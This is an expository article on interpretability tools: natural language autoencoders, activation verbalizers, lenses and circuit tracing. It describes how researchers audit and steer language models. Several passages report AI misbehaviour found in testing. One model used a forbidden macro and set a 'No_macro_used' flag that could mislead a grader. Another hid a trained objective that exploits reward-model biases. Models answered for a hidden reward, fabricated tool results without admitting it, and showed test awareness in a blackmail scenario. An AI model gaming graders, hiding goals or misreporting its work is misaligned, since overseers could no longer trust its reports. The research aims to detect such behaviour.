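| A contract | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The average error is 0.10 and the average distance is 0.28, so the FVE is 1 − 0.10/0.28, or about 0.64. The descriptions get this score without distinguishing a recipe from a question about a recipe. If the model's next word depends on that difference, the descriptions omit the most important information.

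Real NLAs typically have an FVE of only 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so the gains slow down. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

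FVE isn't a good basis for comparing NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information that the activations should hold.

### Editing a rhyme

The rabbit example from the opening section shows how researchers can use both halves of an NLA. The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentions a verse that will end in "rabbit".

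Besides replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If Δ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions, they steered the model by changing its activation at the line break from *h* to

*h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is again the strength. Adding the difference leaves the rest of the original activation in place, including everything the description failed to mention.

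About half of the attempts succeeded. In one of these, the new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and some were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures on Opus.

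The rhyme experiment has another weakness. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the new direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned the rhyme. An edit that doesn't name the new output would be better evidence.

### From reward to penalty

While testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic found that the model had used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) in a task that prohibited them. The model also added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA descriptions of the model's internal states referred to a grader that this variable might mislead, though nothing in the model's output mentioned one.

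Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then studied a simpler case with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always answered with an odd number without that line. The descriptions did mention the reward, and they also suggested that the model suspected a test.

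The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of one token at the end of the code and averaged the resulting differences to get a steering direction. Adding this direction at that token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. Every answer was still a number. Since "penalty" isn't an odd number, the edit can't have worked just by making a word in the description more likely. It seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer.

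The behaviour depends on the size of the reward and other details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model. The result is good evidence about this setup, but it doesn't show how Opus usually responds to rewards.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

NLAs can also suggest explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one of these conversations, the model's Russian answer didn't seem to depend on the user's mention of vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

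In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the answer began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be treating the user as someone whose first language wasn't English.

This suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. They strongly support the explanation because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. An activation oracle might have confirmed that the model represented the user as Russian, but someone would have had to think to ask, and the question itself could have prompted a plausible guess.

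### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Finding a cause is harder when a model has learned to hide it. Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these and to hide that it was doing so.

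The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Different versions of the test gave it different combinations of four tools: conversations with the model, an NLA, an SAE and a search of the model's training data. To succeed, the auditor had to do more than list the model's odd habits; its report had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated on 22 reports they graded by hand.

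According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the data from the initial training stage, because a search for "reward model" turned up the fake study almost immediately.

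SAEs didn't reliably help in any version. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. In successful audits, the agent typically got the model to show one of its habits and then read NLA descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

The comparison with SAEs isn't quite even. Both tools were trained on general text that didn't include the fake study, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, which had already learned about the study. When a description named the Oxford study, the name may have come partly from the verbalizer's own weights. That information would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't be a reading of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training draws out latent knowledge in the model.

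They also chose the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so the success rate might be even lower in practice.

### Describing the difference between two models

A verbalizer that starts from the original model, before fine-tuning, can't already contain a secret that fine-tuning added. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the difference to an NLA for the original model.

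NLAs train on single activations, so they might not handle a difference between activations sensibly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked this with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". At the most informative token, the resulting descriptions contained the target word (here "queen") 80–87% of the time across four models, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer wasn't just associating the target with one of the added words, since the combination still led to the target 77–82% of the time in cases where the activation for the word in the "woman" position never did so on its own.

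They then applied the method to models that play Taboo, using prompts unrelated to the secret words. For most of the models, some descriptions of the difference named the secret word. The best tokens to read came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't need to generate any text. "Book" was an exception, because the NLA mentioned books whatever a model's secret word was.

Further reinforcement learning, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised one Qwen model's success rate from 9.2% to 35.8% on secret words that weren't in the training examples. The same training raised a Gemma model's rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus also makes known answers necessary again, since somebody has to know the secret words used in training.

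On another task, NLAs did worse than older tools. An AI judge used each method's output to work out what kind of bad advice a Qwen model had learned to give, and its conclusions were graded from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67 and activation oracles 3.18. A method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering averaged 3.55 and needed no training. The NLA descriptions misled the judge because they usually opened with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. This emphasis may be left over from the warm start, whose summaries were largely about genre and style.

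### Concepts longer than one token

Lenses take much less compute than NLAs, but they return single tokens instead of whole phrases. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to get phrases from a lens. In their example, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole to reach it. The J-lens returns only "black", which could also be the start of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

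The Concept Lens method gives the model the original text and the token "black" and prompts it to suggest complete phrases. To test a phrase, the method puts it into a fixed prompt followed by a neutral sentence about Paris and records the activations during that sentence. Subtracting the usual activations for that sentence leaves a direction for the phrase. The phrase ranks highly if this direction matches the original activation.

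Gong and colleagues tried this with five models on 2,400 prompts like the one about the event horizon. The expected phrase was in the top ten for 37% of prompts with the J-lens and 55% with a newer variant, the R-lens. When they added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, so the method is much better at ranking the right phrase highly than at generating it.

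They also replaced one phrase's direction with another's inside the model. In 16–59% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, the answer that fitted the new phrase entered the model's ten most likely next tokens and the old answer dropped out. With random directions, this happened in less than 2% of trials.

The phrases can also differ when the model's answers are the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one self-contradictory. The top phrase was "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

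## How far can such translations be believed?

The descriptions that pointed to Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" also referred to a line that wasn't in the prompt, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". This is a confabulation, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the activation. Readers can catch this mistake by checking the prompt, but they need other evidence to judge what a description says about the model's plans.

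### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. Claims about a passage's theme, such as records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. One, for example, was that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage didn't name.

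The researchers also compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text. A claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had already appeared in descriptions of earlier tokens, so they read NLA descriptions for themes and recurring claims. More training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims, since their share stayed roughly flat while the quality of the writing declined.

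Repetition across descriptions is a useful guide to what to believe, but one verbalizer writes them all, so its biases will recur too. In the Taboo experiments, an NLA mentioned books whatever the model's secret word was, so relying on repetition there would have misled a reader.

Anthropic's researchers applied these rules to a case in which Opus 4.6 ignored the result of a calculation. A user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the model's code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method,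 which traces how features affect one another, showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question. This supports the account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't settle whether "deception" was the right word for what happened when the model answered.

### Is the text a private code?

Even if the descriptions stay readable, ordinary words in them could take on meanings that only the two halves of an NLA share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before the reconstructor processed them. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. Shortening it to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes information.

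Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He had a model outside the NLA pair reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. He measured how far each rewording moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of the distance between the original rebuilt activation and one rebuilt from a description of another conversation. The median rewording moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%. About one rewording in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them. The outside model was closely related to the one the NLA came from, so the two may tend to use some of the same wording.

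Both tests suggest that the reconstructor mostly responds to what the words ordinarily mean. They don't show that the descriptions are true, because a good paraphrase of a false description is also false.

### A false sentence that works

Suppose a layer has only three possible activations, and a verbalizer has one sentence for each:

| Text | Activation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0, 0) | The model is angry with the user |
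| A contract | (0, 1, 0) | The model is pretending to be asleep |
| A poem | (0, 0, 1) | The model is counting backwards |

All three descriptions are false, but each one goes with a single activation. The reconstructor can therefore learn which activation to return for each description, such as (1, 0, 0) for the sentence about anger, and reach a perfect FVE of 1. If the reconstructor responds to meaning, a paraphrase such as "the model is furious with the user" or a French translation will work just as well. To expose the falsehood, someone would have to change the activation that supposedly represents anger and see whether the model became friendlier.

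A real NLA is unlikely to end up with a code this strange, because its warm start ties its words to the text the model is processing. Šekrst and Geld worry more about descriptions that are partly right, like the one in the opening section that correctly said a text was about Texas but added a false claim about the reader's age. The true part can be enough to identify the activation, and anything added affects the score only to the extent that its wording changes the rebuilt activation.

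Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the score and truth. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim related to the text did more harm than losing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that closeness in meaning explains both results, since true claims are on average the closest to the text. If the score measured truth, they say, related and unrelated false claims would count the same. The deleted claims were all about the input, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

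The argument applies to any method that scores descriptions by reconstruction, including a closely related one that a researcher named Chalnev developed independently. NLA descriptions could score highly even if they were usually wrong about what a model is doing, though the argument doesn't show that they usually are wrong.

Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. He compared descriptions by using the reconstructor to see which one produced an activation closer to the original. In the identification test, he compared each NLA description with eight written for other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the matching description produced the closer activation in all 320 comparisons.

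In the other test, a language model changed single claims in each description. For example, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description that said a user was asking about trademark compliance. The original descriptions beat the false versions in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. The false versions could still be matched to their own activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

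The reconstructor's output typically points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Falsifying one claim added only 0.06 degrees to this error on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to light rewording than to one false claim.

Denamganaï's paper is a draft about a single NLA, and the interval is wide enough to include both guessing and a moderately useful judge. He also had to assume that the unedited descriptions were true. If the verbalizer had invented "trademark", neither version was the right choice, and cases like this would move the result towards 50%. A person could tell whether "trademark" or "copyright" was correct by reading the conversation. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check, and the experiment didn't include any.

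### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety testers particularly want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since that suspicion might change its behavior. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. It didn't, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the NLA descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

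Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely and tested whether the descriptions changed too. For each transcript, they took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found awareness in any of them.

In the first comparison, measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. In ordinary use, only 2 of 50 coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

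The researchers then steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, using directions obtained from prompts that told it it was in a test. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum into a message from a chemist who had just made the compound. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

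The ordinary sessions are an important control because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in every thousand, independently of the others, it would flag about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

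The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing. The measure samples only fifty random tokens from a long response, which may explain some of the misses, but even descriptions of tokens right beside such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. A model may therefore suspect a test even if none of its NLA descriptions refer to one.

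Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way to all three changes. They make a similar point about the experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" led Claude to give more odd numbers. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

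I agree that the evidence doesn't justify the word "belief". But if suppressing the state made a model behave worse, a tester would have learned something important, whether the state represented a belief or just the style of the prompt.

Šekrst and Geld suggest checking doubtful claims with the editing method from the rhyme experiment, which takes few resources. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that claim. If it does, steering can show whether the model behaves as it should if the claim is true. They also want developers to publish the error rate for claims that can be checked and treat it as a minimum for those that can't. This rule is cautious, but nobody has shown that claims about processing are wrong at least as often as the checkable ones.

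### Whose knowledge is it?

A description can also be correct without revealing anything new about the model under study, because the verbalizer may have supplied the answer itself. This could have happened with the names of chief executives in the Patchscopes tests. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if we can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their work first appeared in September 2025, so it covers earlier methods but not NLAs.

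They tested Patchscopes and the LatentQA method on two models with questions in six categories, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. For comparison, they gave each model the original text and the question, without any activations. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

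The text alone was enough to match or beat both methods. The verbalizers may still have used the activations, but a good score on these questions is not evidence that they conveyed information beyond what was in the text.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. When it had every token's activations, answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LatentQA's in most categories. This supports the earlier worry that a verbalizer could do well just by reconstructing the text.

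To separate the two models' knowledge, researchers trained the target model on biographies of invented people and didn't show these to the verbalizer. In one version, each person's country, food and hobbies fitted stereotypes about the name, and LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time. In another version, the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people, and accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

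They also tried the reverse, pairing a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people with a target that hadn't. A faithful translation should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers must be luck, especially for Patchscopes, which gets a separate attempt for every layer that receives the activation. Even so, the higher scores suggest that the verbalizer was supplying its own knowledge.

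The zeros are harder to interpret. An activation for a name may represent only the name, and the target model may retrieve the person's favourite food later, when a question requires it. If so, a verbalizer that leaves out the food isn't making a mistake, because the activation doesn't contain it.

Verbalizers can sometimes report something that only the target has learned, as the activation oracle did when it guessed the secret words in the Taboo experiments. But the oracle already knew words such as "moon". Made-up attributes may be harder because the verbalizer has never learned words for them.

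*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares an oracle with a language model that gets the same tokens as text. The oracle was better at predicting the tokens around a given point in a model's written reasoning, a task close to one it was trained on. Its F1 scores were 0.38 for the next tokens and 0.45 for the previous ones, against 0.30 and 0.20 for the language model. The oracle was almost useless at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give, scoring 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it confabulated regardless of the problem.

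Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When asked to explain a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that the question itself prompted this guess.

### What the texts add

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report better evidence that descriptions can contain more than a model says when asked directly. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. They then repeated the questions, replacing each document with NLA descriptions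 of a few activations from it. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the documents.

The descriptions can't contain evidence about the writer that wasn't in the document. The most likely explanation is that Qwen detects a writer's age or native language when predicting the next word, but doesn't use this information well when someone asks about it. This information seems to meet Li and colleagues' definition of privileged information, at least for the prompts Bazzani and Mossing tried.

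The NLA's training may also have contributed. Its warm start used descriptions written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these may have taught the verbalizer to comment on things like period or dialect. The descriptions probably aren't the whole explanation, because scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which didn't use them.

Claude Opus 4.8 identified the writer's native language much more accurately than Qwen when both had only the document, so a better model is the better choice for someone who only wants that answer. The NLA descriptions are more useful for learning what Qwen itself has picked up.

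Another of their tests involved office tasks that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool was broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it made up a result and didn't admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the made-up part contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest Qwen represented the result as fake. The false-alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. The test's outcomes varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use it to compare NLAs, but it has the advantage that they knew Qwen had invented the result.

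### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by training the NLA with an extra reward for 50 more rounds after the usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. For this reward, Opus 4.8 graded each description from 1 to 9 on how well its claims matched the text and several possible continuations. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Most other abilities didn't suffer noticeably, though the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

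Penalising false claims throughout training gave a worse result, because the descriptions became vague. One source text was an announcement for a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA linked the event to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with penalties described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which avoids naming the wrong university but tells the reader less.

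The extra reward didn't depend on claims that the grader couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state. Those claims may have become more accurate along with the rest, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### More training, worse descriptions

Improving the reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that results on their evaluations improved during NLA training, although some gains were small. With the Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved over the first 100 rounds, but performance on the period of a book and on mathematical reasoning then declined, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

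Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps reconstruction may crowd out information more useful to a reader. A description can help the reconstructor by quoting the original text. They trained a reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard NLA.

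### Unwritten working and changed prompts

In the mathematics evaluation, Qwen had to answer problems without writing out any working. A judge decided whether an NLA description named a method Qwen could plausibly have used, such as Vieta's formulas, which relate the solutions of an equation to its coefficients. A verbalizer that only recognised the type of problem could pass this test without detecting the method Qwen used. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, also tested whether verbalizers could reveal unwritten reasoning on mathematics problems. Their answer for NLAs built on open models was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

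If a description explains why a model gave an answer, it should help us predict when the answer would have been different. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking each correct answer, followed by one where the square marked a wrong answer. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked answer but would have been right without the square, and sometimes it would have made the same mistake anyway. A judge had to use the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to tell these cases apart. Neither training the NLA beyond the first 100 rounds nor improving its design made the judge noticeably better at this.

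*Would This Change Your Answer?*, a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, tested whether explanations help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits its prompt. Bazzani and Mossing write that several methods that use activations, including NLAs, gave no better predictions than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt. In that case, a more accurate description of an activation wouldn't help much, and the best way to find out whether a hint changed the answer would be to remove the hint and run the model again.

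## Can the steps of a computation be told in words?

Even a perfect description of an activation covers only one point in a computation. It may correctly mention Texas without explaining how the model got from "Dallas" to Texas, or whether later layers use Texas to choose an answer. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to trace these steps by finding which features affect which others, from the prompt to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5.

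### A stand-in with readable parts

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process the information at each token. MLP layers are hard to trace because an interpretable feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, such as ReLU, so a researcher would have to follow all of those neurons to find out what one feature does.

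A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a*ₖ lists the feature activations at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *n* is

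*ŷ*ₙ = *W*₁→ₙ*a*₁ + *W*₂→ₙ*a*₂ + … + *W*ₙ→ₙ*a*ₙ

where *W*ₖ→ₙ holds the directions that features from layer *k* add at layer *n*. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a closer copy, the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier one. In the copy, they hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence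 that the features are right, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

With everything else fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. Here are some made-up contributions to a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

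| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Say a capital" | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| "Dallas", directly | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error term | | | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 6. If the feature is active only above 4.5, it turns off without "Texas" (6 − 2 = 4) or without "say a capital" (3.5), but stays on without the direct link from "Dallas" (5). So the graph predicts the effect of changing a feature. It can't explain the 0.5 from the error term, which has no label and no inputs of its own.

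### From millions of edges to a sentence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

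Researchers then label the remaining features by hand, sometimes starting from automatic labels, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered. Grouping is often necessary because a feature can be narrower than any convenient word for it. When the researchers chose twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, so "say 'during'" is a reasonable name for a group of features but not for any one of them.

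The final diagram may have only a handful of boxes, each with a short label. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The completeness scores therefore apply to graphs that are still too complicated to describe in a few sentences.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

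For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Haiku has a path that is easy to follow. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin", the model's answer.

The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to combine identifying the state with recalling a memorised answer. Highlighting words in the prompt couldn't tell these two routes apart.

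Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, activity in the Texas group fell, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

For the replacement test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. Replacing the Texas group with this one on the Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento", the answer mentioned in the opening section. Other substitutions also worked, although some that didn't involve a US state required activating the substituted features more strongly.

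This bears mainly on the last of the opening section's four questions, whether a text can explain why the network gave its output. The sentence "The model identified the state as Texas and then named its capital" is readable and correctly predicts what happens when the state changes, but it omits the shortcut and many smaller contributions. Still, a critic who says that no sentence can ever give a true reason for a network's answer has to explain why this one doesn't count. The explanation doesn't meet Landgrebe's stricter standard, because this graph covers only one prompt.

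### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a harder test of ordinary language, because people already have a standard description of how to do it. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has two main paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates features for sums that end in 5.

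The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. (The graph also has features of intermediate precision, so this summary simplifies it.)

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate of about 92 remained, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Its last digit, 8, is what adding 9 to 9 would give. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

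Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

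The features were also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The description "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" therefore fits more than one kind of prompt.

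Labelling features was difficult even for addition. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. They made this mistake before checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that is impossible for most subjects. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where there is no table of right answers.

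### A lookup table or a spiral?

The addition features work like entries in a lookup table. Part of the reason is mathematical. A feature adds up weighted inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose we want one feature to detect every sum of 5 in a single step, so it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the total above the threshold, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

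because both sides contain the same four numbers. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate step, and the table entries provide one.

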